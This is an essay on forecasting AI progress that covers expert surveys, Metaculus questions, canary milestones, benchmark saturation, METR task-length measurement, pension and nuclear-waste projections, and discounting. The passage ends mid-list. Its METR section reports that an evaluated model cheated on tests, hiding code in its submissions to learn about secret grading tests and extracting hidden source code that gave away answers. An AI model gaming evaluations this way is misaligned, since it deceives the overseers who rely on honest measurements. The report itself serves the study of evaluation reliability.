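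Before the question about all occupations, people had estimated automation dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had named a job they expected to be among the last automated. The most popular choices were in computing and mathematics. Picturing a difficult job may have made full automation harder to imagine. This seems a better explanation than disruption, but the survey provides no way to test it, because everyone who answered about all occupations had answered the same earlier questions. AI Impacts could test it by asking some people about all occupations first.

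The 2116 figure also matches almost no respondent's opinion. Adamczewski found that the probabilities for 2080 and 2100 fall into two clusters, one near zero and one near 100 per cent. Averaging them gives a very flat curve, which in his reconstruction reaches 50 per cent in 2110 and 80 per cent only in 2843. On a curve that flat, the 50 per cent year can move by decades when a small share of respondents moves from one cluster to the other.

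### Thirteen years earlier in fourteen months

AI Impacts has asked about both milestones in every survey. These are the years in which the combined probability reached 50 per cent:

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The big change came between 2022 and 2023, when the first date moved 13 years earlier and the second 48. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had come out between the two surveys, and researchers had come to expect the milestones sooner. The wording can't explain the change, because the questions stayed nearly identical, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). AI Impacts had widened its invitations from two venues to six, but where Grace and colleagues checked, people from the original two gave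 very similar answers to everyone else. Even the form of the question that produced the later date in 2023 gave 34 years, less than the combined figure of 37 for 2022.

Forecasts for specific tasks changed much less. For 32 narrower tasks that appeared in both surveys, the expected date moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 moved later. Most of these tasks were expected within ten years, so smaller shifts would be likely. Still, the news of 2023 seems to have affected people's general impression of AI more than their view of what it would be able to do next.

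AI Impacts collected answers for its latest survey in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. The Hungarian business news site Portfolio reports in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that 2,052 people replied to 19,874 invitations, and that the analysis covers 1,580 of them. The survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because they now publish less in the venues where AI Impacts finds people to invite. The answers also predate the coding agents of 2025, so the 2042 date is a poor guide to what researchers believe now.

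The gap between the two milestones has nearly halved since 2022, but only because both dates have moved closer to the present. Respondents are no nearer to treating the milestones as the same event. In 2022 they expected all occupations to take 3.7 times as long as all tasks, counting from the survey date, and in 2024 they expected 4.1 times as long.

A forecaster who expects to move her date earlier next year should move it now, so repeated revisions in one direction can be a sign that people react too slowly. They can also result from a run of surprising news, and two sizeable revisions are too few to tell which it was. Only part of the probability curve has moved earlier. Between 2016 and 2023, the date by which respondents gave a 50 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence moved 14 years earlier, but the date for a 10 per cent chance moved two years later, from 2025 to 2027.

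### What goes into a headline year

The AI Impacts surveys are one source of dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Other sources give very different dates, partly because they use different definitions and conditions.

Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, has two questions on AGI. The easier one requires a single system to pass a conversation test, resolve ambiguous sentences, do well in the mathematics section of an American university entrance exam and learn an old video game from limited play. The harder one includes a two-hour conversation test with judges who try to expose the machine, exams in many subjects, and a robot that can assemble a model car. In July 2026, Metaculus listed a forecast of August 2028 for the easier question, from about 1,800 forecasters, and October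 2032 for the harder one, from about 1,900. Sarma and colleagues note that such forecasts had once put AGI about fifty years away but by 2025 put it about five years away, even for definitions that involve robots.

The Forecasting Research Institute gives its panel of experts a much more demanding definition, under which AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median forecast for the year of agreement was 2050.

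A forecaster who gives a conditional median of 2050, and an 80 per cent chance that the condition holds, puts the overall chance of arrival by 2050 at 40 per cent, not 50. Her overall probability reaches 50 per cent only when the conditional one reaches 62.5, because 0.625 × 0.8 is 0.5. If she spread the later half of her conditional probability evenly over 2050 to 2100, that would happen around 2062, about twelve years after the conditional median. It would happen sooner if she thought arrival more likely early in that period.

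| Milestone | When people answered | 50 per cent year |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus's easier set of tests | July 2026 | 2028 |
| Metaculus's harder set, with a robot | July 2026 | 2032 |
| Every task, if science isn't disrupted | December 2024 | 2042 |
| Every mainly non-physical occupation, if most of the panel agrees before 2100 | April–May 2026 | 2050 |
| Every occupation | December 2024 | 2098 |

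Definitions don't account for the whole seventy-year range, since different people gave these answers at different times. But definitions also make a large difference when the forecasters are the same. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* covers the superforecasters in the institute's 2022 tournament on threats to humanity. They gave a 50 per cent chance of "advanced AI" by 2060. In a survey after the tournament, they gave only a 13 per cent chance of AGI by 2070, where AGI meant cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or that transforms the world to a similar degree. Both answers can be right, since the second milestone is much harder to reach, but someone who saw only one would get the wrong idea of what superforecasters expect.

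Under a loose enough definition, AGI may already exist. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by the publication Cybernews, which defined AGI as AI that can match a well-trained person at a wide range of intellectual tasks. About 22 per cent thought it existed already, and another 24 per cent expected it within two years. The poll is small and it isn't clear how Cybernews found its respondents, but it suggests a complication for the Forecasting Research Institute's question, because years may pass between the first panel members becoming convinced that AGI exists and most of the panel agreeing.

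### A bad instrument or no instrument?

Some people would conclude that these answers aren't forecasts. If a researcher's estimate of the time until machines outperform people doubles when the question is rearranged, she may not have had a date in mind. Adamczewski mentions the view that expert opinion on the subject is "undefined or unstable". Grace and colleagues support it further by citing an experiment in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Those who first saw the odds of other unlikely events gave much lower answers. Answers to the different wordings differed by a factor of up to nearly a million.

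The other view is that people do have relevant beliefs, but surveys measure them badly. A survey that repeats its questions can still show that researchers expect something sooner than they did before, even if neither form gives the right date. The wording has also had a fairly regular effect, with the fixed-date form giving later answers each time. This would be surprising if people were answering at random.

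In 2019, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues put the same two forms of the question to 289 researchers whom they had not surveyed before (*Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers*, 2022). They got a combined date of 2060, almost the same as AI Impacts got in 2016 and 2022. Groups of researchers therefore give stable answers when the wording and the news stay the same. This is evidence that the surveys measure something, but it could be a shared impression of how far away such machines feel.

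The second view is more convincing for changes over time than for the dates themselves. The problem is also worse than "noisy" answers, because noise shrinks as more people answer, while the difference between the two forms of the question doesn't. A survey of 20,000 researchers would only measure that difference more precisely. AI Impacts gives the two forms equal weight, which is reasonable when nobody knows which is better, but there is no reason to expect their errors to cancel out.

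Adamczewski also pools the two milestones, arguing that people will quote a single result whatever the survey's authors do. Of seven papers that cited a date from the 2023 survey, six gave only the earlier milestone. His pooled curve reaches 20 per cent in 2048 and 80 per cent in 2103, and he recommends quoting both years instead of a median. Quoting two years is a clear improvement. Pooling is harder to justify, because if respondents misunderstood one of the questions, averaging it with the other carries the error into the combined result. The pooled median of 2073 is decades away from both of the original dates. The two years also don't show how much the researchers disagree. For 2048, a quarter of them gave a probability below 1 per cent and another quarter gave a probability above 60 per cent.

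Better ways of asking could remove some of the inconsistency. AI Impacts gives each person only one form of the question, to avoid confusion, so respondents never find out that they would have contradicted themselves. An interviewer could ask both questions, point out the conflict and let the person resolve it. Gordon and Helmer's experts in 1964 did answer in both forms, in successive rounds. On Metaculus, forecasters draw a whole probability curve over arrival dates, which makes this kind of contradiction impossible. But consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, because someone who said 20 years to one question and 40 to the other could become consistent by choosing either.

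AI Impacts' *FAQ* makes a more modest case for the surveys. It argues that governments base decisions on guesses about AI whether or not they admit it, and that the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than those of whoever is in charge. It recommends treating the answers as rough estimates that need more careful analysis. This is fair, provided that the people in charge treat 17 and 34 years as equally good measures of the same opinion. The surveys alone can't justify a policy that makes sense only if the right number is 17.

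Old surveys help little in deciding how far to trust new ones. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) mentions a poll that Donald Michie took at a lecture series in London in 1972. Most of the audience thought that something like human-level machine intelligence was at least fifty years away. They were right, but "fifty years or more" would be right for any arrival date from 2022 on.

Comparing Brier scores on the surveys' narrower tasks as the dates pass could eventually show which form of the question produces more accurate forecasts. The 2023 survey had 39 of these tasks, from folding laundry to writing a hit song, with around 250 people answering about each and the same random split between the two forms. Scoring the forecasts would be difficult because a task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get a machine to do it within a year of choosing to, so it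 may have been feasible for years without anyone trying. The tasks also depend on much the same advances, so the results would be closer to one test than to 39 separate ones. If AI improves faster than most researchers expected, the form that produces earlier dates will score better on nearly all of them.

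## What do capability milestones gain and lose against dates?

Capability milestones let a forecast include things that a date leaves out, such as which advance has to come before another and what would follow from it. But the forecaster gives up the calendar, which everybody agrees on and which never becomes obsolete. Measurements of capability can disagree. In 2026, testers got three estimates of one AI model's ability, the largest more than twenty times the smallest. Another model got two very different scores on one test on the same day. These problems have partial remedies, some of which bring dates back in.

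### Watching for canaries

Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, object that surveys of dates can't explain why experts disagree or what would change their minds. Researchers who expect human-level AI in 17 years and researchers who expect it in 34 may foresee the same obstacles or different ones. Cremer and Whittlestone propose looking for early advances that make many later ones possible, which they call canaries, after the birds miners used to detect bad air.

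Their method starts from an event that people would want to be warned about and has three steps:

1. Ask experts about things they know first-hand. Machine-learning researchers have no special knowledge of the route to human-level AI, but they know what their own methods can't do. Psychologists know which human abilities machines lack. The organisers turn each limitation into a milestone.
2. Have the experts draw a map of the milestones, with an arrow from A to B wherever progress on A would allow progress on B. They argue about the arrows and vote if they can't agree.
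3. Pick out the milestones with many outgoing arrows, and the bottlenecks that researchers can't get around. These are the canaries.

One of their examples is election manipulation. People who run online campaigns might report that voters stop replying once they notice they are talking to a bot. Language experts would then map the advances that would make bots more convincing. If software that detects the mood of a message had many outgoing arrows, it would be a canary, and a regulator could monitor it without knowing when bots will be able to swing an election.

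The other example is machine intelligence at the level of an average adult. Cremer had interviewed 25 experts, from computer scientists to neuroscientists, about what was holding current methods back. *Artificial Canaries* turns their answers into a map with three canaries: the ability to represent a thing's features separately and recombine them, flexible memory, and the ability to reason about things nobody can see, such as another person's intentions.

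How informative a canary is depends on what the arrows mean. Suppose B is impossible without A and takes at least five years once A exists. Then the probability of B by 2045 can't exceed the probability of A by 2040. As long as A doesn't exist, a planner can rely on B being at least five years away, without forecasting A's date. If A merely helps, its absence is only weak evidence that B is far off, because researchers may find another route. A's arrival is a useful warning only if B usually follows and there is time to react before it does. The method requires an arrow to mean only that A helps bring about B, though experts can specify more.

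Cremer and Whittlestone drew their map for machine intelligence as an illustration and call it far from definitive. Such a map has proved hard to use. They expected the ability chosen as the first canary to underpin grammar and mathematical reasoning. Language models have since become fluent, and AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, but there was no recognised moment when AI reached the canary. The models may have acquired the ability or managed without it. The canary had no agreed test, which it needs as much as any forecasting question does.

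Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher, had already suggested some canaries, or early warning signs, in 2020. According to *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)*, they included programs that formulate their own learning problems, fully self-driving cars, and systems that can answer complex questions in conversation. By the end of 2022, chatbots could answer such questions fairly well, but driverless taxis served only parts of a few cities. A list that doesn't show how its milestones are connected gives no guidance on what to conclude when one has been reached and another hasn't.

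Cremer and Whittlestone recommend a low bar for what counts as a canary, because watching a few false ones does less harm than missing a real one. They also admit that a good map might speed up the research it tracks by showing people where to work.

### A forecast with one assumption and no date

The economist Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) is a long conditional forecast. He assumes that engineers will one day be able to scan a human brain, model its cells and run the model on a computer, so that it behaves as the person would. He calls the result an em, short for emulation. Most of the book applies standard economics, physics and social science to a world with cheap ems.

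Hanson argues, for example, that a company that needs more accountants can copy a good one. It will keep copying as long as another accountant brings in more than it costs to run, so competition pushes wages down to roughly the cost of the hardware and electricity. People with biological brains can't live on such wages, so they have to live on investments. Factories can also produce computers much faster than parents can raise workers, so he thinks the economy might double every month or so.

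None of these steps depends on when ems arrive. Hanson guessed that they might arrive within about a century, but a reader who expects them in three centuries can judge the argument about wages on the same grounds.

The argument does depend on an order of events, so leaving out the date didn't protect the forecast from being overtaken. Hanson assumes that ems arrive before anyone builds machines that can do human jobs without copying a brain. If such machines come first and cost less to run, employers will have little use for ems. Progress in AI since 2016 has made that more likely, while brain emulation still looks distant. By 2024, researchers had mapped the connections between the roughly 140,000 neurons of an adult fruit fly, but a human brain has about 86 billion.

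### Forecasts that can never be late

If someone had predicted in 1964 that fusion would one day supply the grid, nobody could ever prove them wrong, because it might still happen later. The RAND panel's median forecast of 1986 could at least be checked when that year came.

Hanson's conditional forecast can be proved wrong, but only once ems exist. He expected his analysis to be a useful guide to at least 30 per cent of the futures in which his key assumptions hold.

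An organiser can still score conditional forecasts fairly by applying the Brier score if the condition occurs and cancelling the question if it doesn't. Let a be the probability of the condition, q the forecaster's real probability that the consequence follows, and p the probability she states. Her expected score is

a × [q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²]

This is lowest when p equals q, whatever the value of a, so she has no reason to misstate her view. But she has less reason to think hard about an unlikely condition. If she believes 70 per cent and carelessly writes 50, her expected score gets worse by 0.04 when the condition is certain and by only 0.004 when it has a 10 per cent chance. If she answered a hundred questions with conditions that unlikely, she could expect about ten to count.

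Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional questions because officials want to know how timelines would change under different policies. Such questions are easy to misread. Governments are more likely to triple spending on fusion after a promising experiment, so a high probability of success if spending triples doesn't show that the money would help.

A forecaster who doesn't want to wait for ems can add questions that can be settled sooner, such as whether anyone will have emulated a mouse's brain by 2040 well enough that the virtual mouse can run a maze the real one had learned. The answer is informative only if believers and doubters expect different results. Suppose someone who takes Hanson's scenario seriously gives the mouse a 60 per cent chance and a sceptic gives it 20. Success would then triple the odds in favour of the first view, and failure would halve them.

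The mouse would also be evidence only about whether ems will arrive, not about what they would do to wages. To test the wage forecast, the forecaster needs an early consequence, such as whether pay collapses in the first occupation that software can do alone. The experts consulted by Gruetzemacher and colleagues put validating partly unresolved forecasts among the highest priorities for research on AI forecasting. Intermediate questions are a good way to validate such forecasts, but they work by adding dates.

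### A test that lasted fourteen months

FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. When Epoch released Tier 4, the hardest level, in July 2025, the best AI model solved about 5 per cent of its 50 problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of 43. It then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to the Chinese technology site QbitAI.

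The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch had corrected the set in June 2026, in an update that addressed errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. If an official answer is wrong, a correct solution is marked wrong, so the highest possible score on the original set may have been well below 100 per cent. But that can't explain most of a rise from 5 per cent to nearly 100.

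MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, stayed useful a little longer. According to Sarma and colleagues, GPT-3 scored about 43 per cent in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4 per cent in 2023, close to the roughly 90 per cent that human experts score. Many leading models have since clustered in the high 80s, so their scores hardly distinguish them.

Once a benchmark is saturated, its score has almost no room left to rise, so it is hard to use for following progress towards something further away. This doesn't affect a forecast of when an AI would score 90 per cent on Tier 4, because that question has already been answered.

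Well-known tests also become targets, because a company can prepare a model for a test in a way that nobody can prepare one for the year 2076. Sarma and colleagues recount that OpenAI funded the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who had contributed learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 results. That was before Tier 4 existed, and access doesn't prove that OpenAI trained on the problems.

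### A scale without a top mark

METR's task length is an attempt at a measure that can't saturate in this way. METR pays skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. Where nobody has a reliable time, it uses an estimate. A model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results. The curve gives the model's chance of success, p, on a task that takes a person t hours:

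p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

When t equals h, p is 50 per cent, so h is the model's task length. The other number, β, controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With an h of 12 hours and a β of 0.6, for example, a model succeeds at about 82 per cent of one-hour tasks, half of 12-hour tasks and 30 per cent of 48-hour tasks. It succeeds at least 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 70 minutes or less.

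The scale has no upper limit, but METR (2026), in a post on its modelling assumptions, counted about 230 tasks in its collection, none longer than 30 hours. For a model that can do most of these, a handful of long tasks determines where the curve crosses 50 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, had a task length of almost 12 hours on the whole collection, but 7 hours and 11 minutes without the tasks that METR had made public. The difference was mainly due to the model's very good results on a few public machine-learning problems.

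The human times are also imprecise. METR estimates that four out of five individual attempts come within a factor of three of a task's true length. The longest recorded times are therefore more likely to be overestimates, which tends to make the best models look better than they are. METR now warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

### Eleven hours, 71 hours or more than 270

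METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same test software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests METR would use to mark it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. These are the results under three ways of treating such attempts:

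| Attempts with cheating | Task length | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

How METR counts the cheating matters so much because some of it was on long tasks, which determine the far end of the curve. If METR counts those attempts as successes, it loses most of its evidence that the model fails at long tasks. The fitted curve then doesn't fall to 50 per cent until tasks are at least nine times as long as the longest in the March collection. If METR leaves the attempts out, it has no data for several of the most informative tasks, which is why the upper end of the interval exceeds five years of full-time work.

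METR normally counts cheating as failure. That is reasonable for measuring what a model does when told to follow the rules, but it may underestimate ability, since a model that cheated might have been able to solve the problem without cheating. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It judged from other test scores and the long-term trend that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals.

This disagreement causes only a modest error in a forecast date because, as with transistors, the trend is fast. If task length doubles every four months, going from 11.3 to 270 hours takes about a year and a half, so a 270-hour milestone has either arrived already or is about that far away.

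METR can extend the scale by adding harder tasks, but it then has to retest old models. When it enlarged the set of tasks in January 2026, it re-estimated only 14 of 33 models, partly because some of the others were no longer publicly available (METR, 2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's next round of results in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), relying on a report in The Information, says that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

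The new collection also includes work that a computer can't mark. METR asked models to design evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So scores on an open-ended scale can keep rising without measuring the abilities that a particular forecast depends on.

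### Two scores on the same day

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games whose rules the player has to work out. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best of the leading AI models scored about half a per cent. On 3 September, the foundation reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 per cent in its standard set-up and 99.9 per cent in another.

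A set-up here is the software that passes information to a model and carries out its moves. The higher-scoring set-up used OpenAI's own features to manage what the model keeps in its working memory during a long game. The foundation uses the 62.7 per cent figure to compare models, because the set-up behind it doesn't favour any one company. OpenAI says that Astra saturates the test. Both have a point, since a standard set-up makes the comparison fair, but a customer may well use the model with OpenAI's features.

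Whether a prediction that an AI would score 90 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026 was right would depend on the set-up, unless the question had specified one. Forecasters can prevent this by specifying the conditions in advance, including the model version, the tools it may use, the amount of computing power and the marking method. But this narrows the question. If it specifies today's standard set-up, it may miss a model that does the job in some other way, just as the question about steamships would have missed the aeroplane. Asking about both set-ups takes little extra work, and forecasters then don't have to guess which one will matter.

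A question that names a year still has this difficulty if it asks about a capability. "What will the best model score at the end of 2027?" needs the same detailed terms. Dates have a clear advantage here only when the question is about something people already measure in a settled way, such as population.

Astra's results also led to an argument about whether it was artificial general intelligence. The foundation did not claim that it was, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, disputed that it was. Better testing alone wouldn't settle this, because people define the term so differently. Sarma and colleagues add that a system which beats people in 80 per cent of fields could be very close to general intelligence or very far from it, depending on what the other 20 per cent are.

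### Mathematics before laundry

In AI Impacts' first survey, in 2016, researchers expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-shop employee by about 2022. They didn't expect an AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam, a very hard mathematics competition for North American undergraduates, until around 2050. In November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its mathematics model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, on which the best student had scored 90.

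Robots could fold some laundry by then, but slowly. Dyna Robotics said its machine folded napkins at about 60 per cent of a person's speed. DeepSeek reported the Putnam result itself, on problems that had been public for almost a year, so it is weaker evidence than a supervised sitting would be. Even so, the researchers had placed these two milestones almost thirty years apart, apparently in the wrong order.

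The researchers gave separate estimates for mathematics and laundry, without claiming that the first depends on the second, and the order only reflected how hard each task looked. An order is more trustworthy when the forecaster can explain why one thing needs the other, as an electricity grid needs power stations. That is a good reason to draw the arrows on a canary map, and to be suspicious of milestones listed merely from easy to hard.

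Milestones can also arrive without the effects people expect. By early 2025, AI models could write working code for many tasks that take a programmer up to an hour, and programmers expected this to save them time. In a randomised trial by METR, experienced open-source developers did some jobs with AI tools and others without. Sarma and colleagues report that the developers were 19 per cent slower with the tools, although they believed the tools had made them 20 per cent faster.

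The trial tested early-2025 tools on people who knew their code very well, and the expected effect may have come later. In November 2026, METR published a heavily redacted study suggesting that AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic. The evidence is still disputed. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi gives speed-ups of about 1.7 or 1.9, depending on whether the estimate includes Anthropic's recent internal models. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data released by OpenAI and Google to argue that AI manages much shorter tasks in those companies' real work than METR's scale suggests.

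A forecaster can allow for such delays by treating the capability, its use and its effects as separate milestones and stating the expected time between them. For example, "Programmers will be a quarter faster within three years of a model reaching a task length of one hour" is a conditional forecast that can turn out wrong. Without the three-year limit, the forecaster could respond to every disappointing trial by saying that more time was needed.

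### An attempt to forecast milestones from public data

In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, the molecular biologist and AI consultant Fabricio Costa (2026) explains why he couldn't forecast AI milestones as he had set out to do. He planned to track AI ability against the computing power used to train each model, much as climate scientists tie warming to cumulative emissions. He would then have forecast the computing power used in training at a given date and, from that, AI ability.

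His record runs to 12 August 2026 and covers 62 AI systems. He found estimates of training compute for 43 of them and METR task lengths for 26, but only seven had both. Companies that keep their models closed mostly don't publish how much computing power they use, and none of the 35 downloadable systems in his record had a METR task length. One can draw a line through seven points but can't tell from them whether computing power, better algorithms or something else produced the improvement.

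The tests changed as well. Costa compared seven models that METR had measured on both its old and new sets of tasks, and found that a doubling on the old set corresponds to about a 2.3-fold increase on the new one. An ability that doubled every seven months on the old set would therefore double about every 5.8 months on the new one, even though the models were the same. With so few models, the true increase could be anywhere from barely more than 2-fold to about 2.6-fold. Costa calculates that he would need about 31 models measured on both sets to detect a 10 per cent distortion reliably. London's flood planners didn't have this problem when they compared the sea level at Southend with older records, because the length of a centimetre had stayed the same.

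Costa also counted 71 substantive measurements in his record, and 52 of them came from METR's task-length programme. A flaw in METR's method would affect nearly three quarters of the evidence.

The audit is a preprint by a single author, and its percentages describe the systems he chose rather than the whole field. AI companies know how much computing power they used and could fill many of the gaps, but outsiders who publish forecasts mostly have to work with public data.

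Costa could define what he wanted to forecast, but he couldn't derive a year from the public record without strong extra assumptions. That is a problem for questions about when AI will gain an ability, and equally for questions about whether it will have that ability by a fixed date. It matters less for forecasts of which abilities depend on others, or of what would follow from gaining one. Costa would still let people forecast dates, but he wants them to state which version of a test they mean, how it relates to earlier versions and how the same method would have performed on past data.

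## Which decisions need a date, and which can wait for a trigger?

A decision can wait for a trigger if people can respond faster than the problem grows. Someone who can close a flood gate in an hour needs only a good tide gauge, but London's planners allow thirty years for a new barrier, so they have to forecast sea level that far ahead. Other decisions bind people for so long that no warning would come in time. Two American examples are burying nuclear waste and setting the taxes that pay for public pensions. Both require very long-range calculations, but officials deal with unknown technology very differently in the two cases.

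### Pension taxes and the year 2100

Social Security, the American public pension system, pays pensions mostly from a tax on current wages. Every year its trustees publish a 75-year projection, long enough to cover the remaining lives of nearly everyone now paying in. They look that far ahead because people need decades of notice of changes to their pensions. Congress decided in 1983 to raise the age for a full pension from 65 to 67, and people born in 1960, the first to face the whole increase, turn 67 in 2027.

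In *Social Security's Financial Outlook*, Munnell (2026) explains how actuaries express the programme's projected shortfall through 2100 as a single figure for today. They add up the present value of the benefits due until then and subtract existing reserves and the present value of expected revenue. The gap is 4.42 per cent of taxable wages. If Congress immediately raised the payroll tax by 4.42 percentage points, the system could pay full benefits until 2100 and still have a year's reserve.

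Technology affects the calculation mainly through growth in output per hour of work, because more productive workers earn more and pay more tax. The Social Security Administration's *The Long-Range Economic Assumptions for the 2026 Trustees Report* (2026) calls future innovation and its effects "extremely difficult to foresee" and relies on long historical trends instead. Its best estimate is growth of 1.63 per cent a year, close to the average of 1.60 per cent from 1969 to 2019, which would multiply output per hour by 3.4 over 75 years. The pessimistic rate of 1.33 per cent would multiply it by 2.7, and the optimistic rate of 1.93 per cent by 4.2.

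This assumes that future inventions will matter about as much as past ones. The historical average includes the effects of the personal computer and the internet, which a forecaster in 1969 would not have had to name. The actuaries treat AI the same way, suggesting that it may help lift growth from the slow 1.20 per cent of 2007 to 2019 back to the long-run average.

That is a sensible baseline, but the range around it is narrow. If a century of growth at 1.63 per cent took place in one decade, output per hour would grow fivefold, and none of the three alternatives comes close to that. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a century's worth of technological progress in a decade is more likely than not, though not all of it would show up in productivity.

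Even small changes in the assumptions matter. Munnell criticises the trustees for raising expected growth over the next decade to 1.62 per cent a year, when the Congressional Budget Office expects about 1.3. That change reduced the gap by 0.10 per cent of taxable wages. Lowering the assumed number of children per woman from 1.90 to 1.75 increased the gap by 0.33 per cent. The actual number of children per woman is 1.59, so the trustees may have to lower their assumption again.

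The fixed horizon causes a problem of its own. After the 1983 reform, the 75-year account showed a tiny surplus. More than half of the deterioration since then, 2.51 percentage points, came from moving the window forward, because each new projection adds another year with a large deficit at the far end. Even if the forecast to 2100 were perfect, a reform that balanced the account exactly until then would show a deficit again in the next year's projection, which would include 2101.

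The projected year when the reserves run out has been more stable. According to the Social Security Administration (2026), projections made over the last 15 years have all fallen between 2033 and 2035, and those made over the last 36 years between 2029 and 2042. The current projection is 2034. Stable forecasts can still be wrong, but this one will be tested in eight years.

### Nuclear waste and the next million years

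The American government chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the site for burying spent nuclear fuel. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2001) limits the most exposed person's radiation dose from the buried waste to 15 millirem a year for the first 10,000 years and 100 millirem a year after that, up to a million years. The average American receives about 300 millirem a year from natural sources.

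The regulations exclude uninvented technology from consideration. The Department of Energy must assume that society, human biology, knowledge and technology stay as they were when it applied for a licence, but that geology, water and climate will change. It must also assume that the most exposed person eats what people in the nearby Amargosa Valley eat now and drinks two litres a day from the most contaminated ground water, and that anyone who accidentally drills into the waste is looking for water with today's equipment.

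The projection is a conditional forecast of what the rock, water and metal would do to people who lived as we do, though nobody expects people to live this way for a million years. It is too cautious if people learn to cure the illnesses that radiation causes, and not cautious enough if they find a new reason to dig at the site.

The million-year limit is better justified than most long horizons because it rests on an estimate of how far ahead the relevant forecast works. Nobody made such an estimate for the year 2000. The Environmental Protection Agency originally chose 10,000 years because uncertainty grows with time. EPA (2008) recounts that a court rejected this limit in 2004 because the law required the agency to follow the advice of the National Academy of Sciences. The academy had found "no scientific basis" for stopping at 10,000 years, since some important exposures might come only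 after several hundred thousand years. It judged that the site's geology would be stable enough to assess for about a million years.

The EPA accepted that a million-year projection deserves less confidence than a 10,000-year one, and noted that other countries give such numbers less weight. According to the Congressional Research Service's *EPA's Final Health and Safety Standard for Yucca Mountain*, the federal government had never before tried to regulate public health so far ahead. The site never opened. Politics, which the projections leave out, stopped the project within ten years of the first standard, when Congress ended its funding in 2011 after long opposition from Nevada.

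### What a far year is worth today

How much a distant date matters to a decision also depends on discounting, which means counting later benefits for less than earlier ones. At a yearly rate r, a benefit t years from now counts for

1/(1 + r)^t

of the same benefit today. The rate makes an enormous difference at long horizons:

| Years from now | At 1% a year | At 3% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.61 | 0.23 |
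| 100 | 0.37 | 0.05 |

A sea wall that prevents £100 million of damage in 2126 is worth £37 million today at a discount rate of 1 per cent and £5 million at 3 per cent. A planner who uses the higher rate has little reason to argue about the forecast for 2126, however good or bad it is.

Economists discount future benefits mainly because money can earn a return elsewhere and because people in the future will probably be richer, so an extra pound will mean less to them. Both reasons would apply even if forecasts were reliable. But a constant yearly risk that the benefit never arrives has the same effect as discounting. If the wall has a 2 per cent chance each year of becoming useless, its expected benefit shrinks by 2 per cent a year.

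The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 1998 that planners who don't know the right discount rate should average the discounted values, not the rates. Uncertainty about the rate then gives the far future more weight. If 1 and 3 per cent are equally likely, a benefit in a hundred years counts for 0.21 of the same benefit today, the average of 0.37 and 0.05. At a flat rate of 2 per cent, it would count for only 0.14.

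The Yucca Mountain limits don't rely on discounting, and it is hard to see how they could. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, one death today would outweigh the deaths, 10,000 years from now, of as many people as have ever lived.

Some philosophers argue that the far future should count for much more than it does. Longtermism is the view that what people ought to do now depends mainly on the effects on the very distant future. An obvious objection is that nobody can predict those effects. Tarsney (2023), in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, tests the objection by comparing two ways to spend a million dollars. In outline, the argument goes like this:

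1. Spent on vitamin A supplements, the money saves about 333 lives, or 10,000 years of healthy life.
2. Spent on preventing human extinction, it raises the chance that civilisation survives the next thousand years by only 2 in 100 trillion. This deliberately low figure comes from dividing a small possible gain by all the work that humanity could do in that time.
3. The difference may not last. Each year there is some probability, r, that a later event wipes it out, for example another catastrophe that would have killed everyone anyway.
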